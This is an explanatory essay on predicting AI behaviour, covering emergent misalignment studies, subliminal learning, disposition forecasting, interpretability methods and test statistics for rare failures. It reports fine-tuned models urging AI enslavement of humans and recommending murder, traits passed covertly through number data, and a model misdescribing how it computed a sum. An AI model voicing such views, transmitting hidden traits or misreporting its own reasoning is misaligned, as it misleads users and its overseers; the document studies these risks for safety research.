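An ability is something a model can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways. The best-known disposition that researchers failed to foresee is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. Their journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments.

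The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that gave code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The requests did not mention security. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of this kind.

The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and recommendations of dangerous or illegal acts. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models showed almost no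 effect.

Three control conditions narrowed down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- Models that the team had trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.
- A third set of models learned from the same insecure code, but here the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either.

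The third control is the most informative, because the responses were identical and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the examples. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program looks malicious in a way that supplying one on request does not.

Other data had similar effects. The team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. Models fine-tuned on these lists also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. Other groups produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. It also appeared in a model that had only been through pre-training, which rules out later safety training as the cause.

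Betley and colleagues write that the original result surprised even researchers in the field. That is weaker evidence than forecasts recorded in advance, since people don't reliably remember what they expected. But the team had expected the model to learn only the narrow task, and described the wider effect as counterintuitive.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is and how easily developers can avoid it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. Models usually mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. But Betley and colleagues had thought, based on their training curves for a 32-billion-parameter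 model, that stopping early would not be enough for that model.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning rate schedule in search of runs that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. Early stopping may therefore preserve alignment by giving up a little performance on the task. A developer who insists on the last few per cent of that performance might be unable to avoid the misalignment.

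Changing the pre-training data has not prevented harmful fine-tuning from making models misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data differed in its content about AI. These differences affected the models' initial behaviour, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Models that had behaved much better at first gave answers about as extreme as the others' after fine-tuning. Testing a model before fine-tuning would therefore have been a poor guide to its later behaviour.

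The usual measurements are also crude. Most studies still rely on the rate of bad answers to Betley's eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets with a single procedure and found that models with the same rate could misbehave in different ways. Researchers also have to separate misalignment from loss of ability, since a damaged model may give bad advice even if its disposition hasn't changed. Such differences in measurement may explain some of the apparent disagreement about how common the effect is.

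### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training examples contained something wrong that a reader could find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used examples with no such visible fault in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call their finding, first published in 2025, subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, researchers told a model, called the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only responses made up of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and chose 10,000 at random. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on these responses. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no instructions, or from teachers told to love other animals, had no such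 effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Betley's insecure code, and Cloud and colleagues also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions almost 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students whose teachers were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested, and it was zero for GPT-4.1 itself.

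A more realistic version used written solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that another model rated as possibly misaligned, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's work. About 8% of the answers from the student trained on the remaining solutions were still misaligned, and a few recommended murder. This result matters in practice because companies often train models on text written by other models.

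Whether a student picks up the teacher's preference depends on which model the student is, and this is the strongest evidence that the numbers did not contain some subtle reference to owls that the filters missed. Any capable model should have been able to learn the preference from such a reference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, passed preferences to each other. The smaller models GPT-4.1 mini and nano started from different weights, and preferences did not pass reliably between models whose starting weights differed. Models also did not pick up the preference when they only read the numbers in a prompt, without fine-tuning.

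Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let Δ_T be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student now takes a small step to bring its own outputs on those inputs closer to the teacher's. If it measures the difference by squared error, that step is Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T, where ε is a small positive number, and so

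Δ_T · Δ_S = ε‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

This product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and almost always moves partly towards it. This holds whether the inputs are numbers, code or noise. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different too, so the right-hand side is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

The team confirmed the idea with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs that had no role in the task. A student that copied only these outputs, on random images with no digits, still learned to recognise digits accurately, provided it had started from the same weights as the teacher or from weights that produced similar behaviour.

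The theorem guarantees a direction for one small step, but developers cannot use it to predict which traits will spread or how strongly after thousands of steps. In open models, preferences for some animals transferred and others didn't, and the researchers do not know why. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The paper's evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Its claim is harder to reconcile with the digit experiment, which used a small network rather than a language model.

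### Forecasting dispositions before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of whether changes in a model's behaviour can be predicted from its training plan. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, before and after. Some datasets were harmless, while others contained flawed examples that ordinary safety filters had missed. The results gave recorded answers to more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this data make this behaviour significantly more common?" The final test used the hardest questions, which were about models and datasets new to the forecasting methods.

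The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. When Chen and colleagues simply showed leading language models the data and asked for a prediction, the models did little better than guessing, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. The models that were about to be fine-tuned scored 0.45 when they predicted their own behaviour.

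A more structured method reached 0.80. A language model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and rated how consistently and how broadly they pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often that behaviour had increased in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. The choice of dataset mattered more than that of model or behaviour.

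This is real but modest progress. The behaviour increased in about 22% of test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the new method. Extra training data stopped helping after about 1,000 cases. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time and measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecasts to clean up training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

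The method also depends on reading the data, which would probably not help against subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues had people inspect the most common number sequences and had language models search the data, but neither reliably detected the trait. To predict this kind of transfer, a developer would need to know which model wrote the data and whether it shared its starting weights with the model being trained. The team therefore recommends that safety checks cover where data and models came from.

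### Missing theory or missing measurements?

Developers can forecast average loss well if they keep the training recipe fixed and don't extrapolate too far. They can also forecast average scores on groups of tasks that small models sometimes get right. They are much worse at forecasting abilities that small models lack entirely, and even worse at forecasting dispositions.

Many failures to predict abilities come from poor measurement. When researchers used finer scores, more attempts per problem and a wider range of models, some apparent jumps became curves they could extend. But these curves are fitted to data, not derived from theory, so nobody can say in advance when one will bend. Du's thresholds are an example of a bend that small models may not reveal. Even for loss, a better theory would help settle how much will remain after further scaling, because the two fits of the same data disagree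 about this.

Dispositions were often easy to measure. Eight questions were enough to reveal emergent misalignment, and any developer could have asked them. But without a theory of how models generalise from their training, nobody had a good reason to ask a model trained on faulty code what it would do as ruler of the world. Testing small models first might even have given false reassurance, since the weaker ones showed almost no effect.

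Chen's forecaster does not fill this gap, because it works only if someone names the behaviour first. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, and testing such forecasts on kinds of bad behaviour left out of the forecaster's training. That would be closer to researchers' position before February 2025, when no one had named the behaviour that training on insecure code would cause in GPT-4o.

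## Does reading a model's internals predict what it will do?

Once training ends, a developer can read the finished weights instead of forecasting what the training plan will produce. Whether reading them helps to predict behaviour depends on how well a researcher understands the network. This section distinguishes four levels of understanding.

| Level | What the researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
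| Naming | Describe what a neuron or feature responds to | "This neuron is active on text about refunds" |
| Explaining | Show how parts of the network together produced a response | "The refund neuron and a date neuron raised the probability of 'expired'" |
| Predicting | Say what the model will do on a prompt before running it | "It will refuse a refund on a ticket bought 31 days ago" |
| Ruling out | Show that no prompt of a given kind leads to a certain behaviour | "It will never reveal another customer's card number" |

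Researchers reached all four levels with a small network that does clock-style addition. It helped that they could run the network on every possible sum. With language models, researchers have mostly got only as far as naming and explaining.

### Three features in two neurons

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, such as "this text is French". Many neurons instead seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones.

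Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: French, legal language and computer code. There aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but each can have its own pattern of activations. If we plot the patterns as arrows, they point 120° apart.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

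To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row of the table and adds the results. An ordinary French text gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Changing negative totals to zero then correctly leaves only French, and the same method works for the other two.

It works less well when features occur together. A French contract produces the sum of two rows, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5 for French, 0.5 for legal language and −1 for code, so the two features that are present appear at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and all three readings are zero.

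Such collisions do little harm if features are rare. If each of three features independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. A two-neuron layer that gave each neuron one feature could not represent the third, and would miss it in the 1% of texts where it appears.

Neuron 1 has negative activations for both legal language and code, so a researcher might give up on interpreting it. Neuron 2 is easier to interpret because its activations are positive for legal language and negative for code. The positive and negative directions are the neuron's poles, and researchers often describe each pole separately.

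Language models are known to represent some tokens in overlapping ways. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, represents each of 50,257 tokens by a list of 1,600 numbers, but at most 1,600 such lists can be at right angles to one another. Researchers disagree about whether the neurons inside the layers also mix unrelated features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is only one possible cause of it.

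### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does use superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions without knowing in advance what the features are. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list h, in which most entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

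h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which favours rebuilding x from few entries of h. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each entry of h has a corresponding direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature. They look at the texts on which the entry is largest and try to name what those texts have in common.

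The penalty can distort what the autoencoder finds. On the French text above, an entry with exactly the right direction would have a loss of (1 − h)² + λh. With λ = 0.1 this is lowest at h = 0.95, so the autoencoder slightly understates how French the text is. The problem is bigger for a French contract, where separate entries for French and legal language, each at full strength, add a penalty of 2λ, but a single entry for "French legal text" adds only λ. If French contracts are common, the autoencoder may learn a combined feature that the original network does not use.

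An encouraging early result came in 2023, when a team at Anthropic divided the 512 neurons in a small, one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human rater who wasn't told which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This rating measured how easily a person could tell what a feature represents, not how well the features predict what the model will do.

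### What the autoencoders missed

In larger models, the features left out a lot of what the network was doing. Researchers can measure how much is missing by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. These figures are rough because he got them by extrapolating scaling laws.

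The names were also less reliable than they looked. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes an attempt to name a random set of autoencoder units by finding a rule for when each one is active. The researchers found rules for 79% of the units, but the rules passed a test on held-out data for only 26% of all units. The rules usually fitted a unit's most typical cases and missed the rest.

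Another check is to train autoencoders on language models whose parameters are still random, so the models have learned nothing. Researchers found that the usual summary scores often did not distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. One likely reason is that text has structure of its own. Even a random network gives the word "Paris" its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature without any learned computation behind it. A high average score was therefore not enough to show that features came from learning, although some features of trained models clearly did.

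In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly. Probes built from a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to put less effort into autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

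The probe's success shows that useful information can be easy to extract from a model's activations. But when a probe detects a harmful request, developers cannot tell from that result whether the model will comply, or how it uses the information. They also need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know what they are looking for.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2025, different teams mapping the same model were getting different features. Researchers lost interest in autoencoders as the single answer, and many moved on to related methods that focus more directly on what a network computes.

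### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder only has to reproduce activations, so it may not capture how the network computed them. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few active features. Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 used a version that covers many layers at once. This let the researchers draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing the active features and how much each one contributed to later features and to the response.

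In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas on the path from Dallas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph was therefore accurate enough for them to predict how a specific change inside the model would affect its answer.

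The same model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the total and one that computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave the school method of carrying the one. Chater and Myers want to question models about their reasons, but in this case the model's explanation clearly didn't match how it had computed the answer.

Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even a successful graph left out part of the computation, including what determined which earlier tokens the attention layers used. Each graph also described only one prompt, which the model had already processed. To predict the response to a new prompt, a researcher has to assume that the same features will be active and interact in the same way.

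In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without transcoders. They reported that a model's neurons could describe its computations as compactly as autoencoder features could. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are*".

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends this by searching for groups of neurons without first choosing a behaviour to explain. In one case, the researchers kept six neurons, plus four that were always active, and removed all the others in the same six layers. The model's next-token probabilities stayed close to the originals, with a median divergence of 0.053, where zero means identical. For a choice between two tokens, that is roughly the difference between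 giving one of them a probability of 50% and giving it 66%. The group therefore explains most of the prediction, but a researcher might not be able to use it to predict which of two close options the model will pick. For many prompts, the method found no such small group.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network can fit all the evidence. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks trained on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and that the same part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match one network, and a single algorithm could match it in more than one place.

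A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and computes

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. One researcher might say that the first neuron detects "a or b", the second detects "a and b", and the network combines them into "one but not both". Another might say that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two. Both accounts give the correct output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

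The logical and counting accounts give different answers if someone enters 2 and 0. The logical account suggests an output of 1, because one input is present and the other is not. The counting account gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the network does output 0. So the choice between explanations that agree on familiar inputs can matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones, which are the ones people most need to predict.

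With a network this small, we can try the odd inputs and see which explanation still holds. For a large model, researchers can run similar tests by changing activations, as Anthropic's team did with Texas and California. Each experiment rules out some explanations, but nobody can list all the possible ones for a model with billions of parameters.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

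Nick Cammarata made the most hopeful recent argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition and gave up on neurons too early. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which helped make the opposite case.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers looked for something the two shared. *What are polysemantic neurons* gives "sleekness" as an example. A neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers who ran such tests found that this neuron responded only to cats and cars.

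Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its response in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two objects have something in common, so a proposed description of what the neuron detects is convincing only when it also holds for objects that did not suggest it.

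Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He thinks these neurons were not specific to dogs. According to Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, they detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as cars and dogs both can. If the network had stored the car feature across unrelated neurons, some later neuron should have read that combination back out, but Cammarata says none did.

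Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer did look incoherent. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that made deep layers learn badly and to weak tools for examining them. He retrained the model with ordinary modern improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Gao tested superposition more directly by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and training the network again from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Gao reports that each instead responded to a broader but still recognisable category. For example, one neuron responded to curves and rings, in place of ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

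*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a mathematical study of networks that represent many rare, distinct properties of their inputs, gives a reason to be careful with this result. The best solution gives each property its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads properties across neurons, much as in the example with French, law and code. Ten neurons in one image model did not behave that way, but curves at different angles are related and merge naturally. A language model that runs short of neurons has to represent subjects that have far less in common.

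Image models also vary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the improvements that made his retrained network readable.

### From image models to language models

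Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understands. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the choice of thresholds, such as the strength below which one ignores an activation.

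Some press coverage compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. But the new project counts neurons that have one main meaning, whereas the 2023 project scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its explanation scores poorly.

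Cammarata argues that a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows twigs, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who knows the history, but a researcher who had correctly labelled it an "iy" neuron early in training would not have predicted that it would later respond to "do it yourself".

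### Goodfire's tests of description and prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a small routing network sends each token to only a few of the many blocks of neurons in a layer. Cammarata is a co-author of the paper.

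To test how many neurons matter at any one moment, the researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that interpretability research can concentrate on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

However, an average can hide large changes in individual skills. If the model's loss was 2, for example, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058. In the earlier example, learning to do sums changed a model's average loss by only 0.0002, so a rise of 0.058 could mean that the model had lost more than 250 skills as rare as that one. The result does not suggest that this happened, but average loss is a poor way to find out.

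Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later parts of the network used its output. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the role it played. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. This evidence bears on explaining neurons as well as naming them, because it concerns what a neuron does in the network and not just which texts activate it.

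For the final tests, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had read a description judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone. This test covered only strong activations.
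- Agents wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is particularly good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because it required inputs that nobody had seen. The 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds for detecting rare events. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct alarm.

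All three tests go further than naming because they involve predicting a neuron's activation on new text, but none involves predicting what the model will write. The simulation test comes closest to behaviour because it measures the effect on the model's output, but only for one neuron at a time, while the rest of the network runs as normal.

### Objections and an outside check

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, cites two more critics. Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford University, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made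 none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

The companion paper appeared about three weeks after Potts's remark, and its measurements partly answer it. They do little to answer Hilton. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they count different things. A researcher could name every neuron accurately and still know very little about how millions of them work together to write a paragraph.

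The first outside check of the companion paper was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on 28 November by a group using the name inneratom-ai (2026). Nobody has reviewed it, and it tests only the claim about sparsity. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

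| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same models show both trends, and which one matters depends on the task. Naming neurons is easier when each is active less often, but explaining a complete response requires accounting for all the neurons that contributed, which in the largest Gemma 3 model means 286,000 for a single token.

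inneratom-ai also found that routing may make neurons look cleaner than they are. If the router sends mostly French text to one block, neurons in that block will appear to specialise in French. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on which token it receives, so the problem may not arise there. It plans a further study to test Cammarata's 90%.

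Until someone does that, the figures on description and prediction for language models come mainly from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Ember, the company's platform for examining and adjusting customers' models, and lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. This commercial interest is more a reason to want independent replication than to disbelieve the results, which fit those of Arora's group and others outside the company.

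### Why names do not add up to a guarantee

Developers want interpretability to do more than name a model's parts. Amodei hopes it could bound the range of errors a model might make, which would allow models to be used where even a few mistakes are too many. Evidence from inside a model would be especially valuable if the model can detect when people are testing it. But bounding a model's errors requires ruling out behaviour, and Nanda's objection is strongest against attempts to do that.

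Hindustan Times reports his deliberately absurd example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects. That name may be accurate, yet the same neuron could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or four. Nobody can check what each combination does, and a dangerous one might never occur in the texts that researchers used to name the neurons.

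The unexplained 2–4% is also a problem. In a network with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, it would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. That gap is small if the goal is a general picture of the model, but it is easily large enough to contain a mechanism for deceiving users, so it matters to anyone trying to rule one out.

Nanda had given up on guarantees by 2025, saying in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he could not see a realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model's messiness to provide them. He still thought interpretability was worth doing as one of several methods that each add some confidence.

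How much confidence an inspection adds depends on how often it would find a fault that is there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden flaw, and that an inspection would find such a flaw 70% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

That is a useful reduction in epistemic uncertainty, but the remaining 3% still matters. The 70% is also the hardest number to estimate. Researchers can plant flaws in models and count how many an inspection finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

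## What can tests show about rare behaviour?

A developer who cannot rule out a flaw by looking inside a model can still test how the model behaves. Tests usually differ from real use, but even if testers drew their prompts at random from the requests users will send, thousands of tests without a failure might reveal little about what will happen over a billion uses.

### What a clean run rules out

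Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests and testers try n requests independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make such a clean run very unlikely, so the usual convention is to exclude any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

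p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers still cannot exclude a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, since a model that never fails would pass the same tests. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

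Another approach is to ask how long a clean record is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

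So a thousand hours without a failure give only even odds of another thousand. The same formula works for requests in place of hours. After 10,000 clean tests, this observer would put the chance of a billion uses without a failure at about 1 in 100,000.

Both calculations assume that testers notice every failure. Developers often have another model grade the answers, because people cannot read millions of them. If the grader catches a fraction d of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so missing half the failures doubles the limit.

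### How risks add up over many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula for a program that handles one input after another. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

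1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step independently carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. A developer who wants fewer than 1% of 1,000-step tasks to contain a failure needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Real steps are rarely independent, because an agent builds on its earlier work. Imagine 10,000 tasks of 1,000 steps each, with the same average rate of 1 failure in 10,000 steps. There will be about 1,000 failures in total, but the number of tasks they affect depends on how they cluster:

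| How failures occur | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Never twice in the same task | 1,000 |
| Independently | about 950 |
| In groups of ten within a task | 100 |
| At every step of a task that goes wrong | 1 |

If the average error rate stays the same, clustered errors affect fewer tasks but do more damage in each. Whether that is better depends on the kind of harm. A small firm may easily reverse one wrong payment but could go bankrupt after a thousand in a row.

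Dependence is more dangerous when mistakes make later mistakes more likely, because the average failure rate then rises during the task. Butler and Finelli note that a fault can corrupt a program's internal state and so affect its later outputs. An agent could similarly write a false statement in its notes and rely on it for hours. If the risk per step is 1 in 10,000 for the first 500 steps and 1 in 1,000 for the next 500, the chance of at least one failure during the task is 42%. A developer who tested only the early steps would have forecast 9.5% for the whole task.

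Butler and Finelli say that when failure rates change over time, testers have to estimate the rate at each point, starting from the states the system would be in by then. A simpler solution is to test whole tasks. After 300 independent tasks without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate per task, even if the steps within a task depend on one another. But testers can't count those tasks as 300,000 independent steps, and a long task costs far more to run than a single prompt.

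### Why safety engineers looked beyond testing

Engineers had the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

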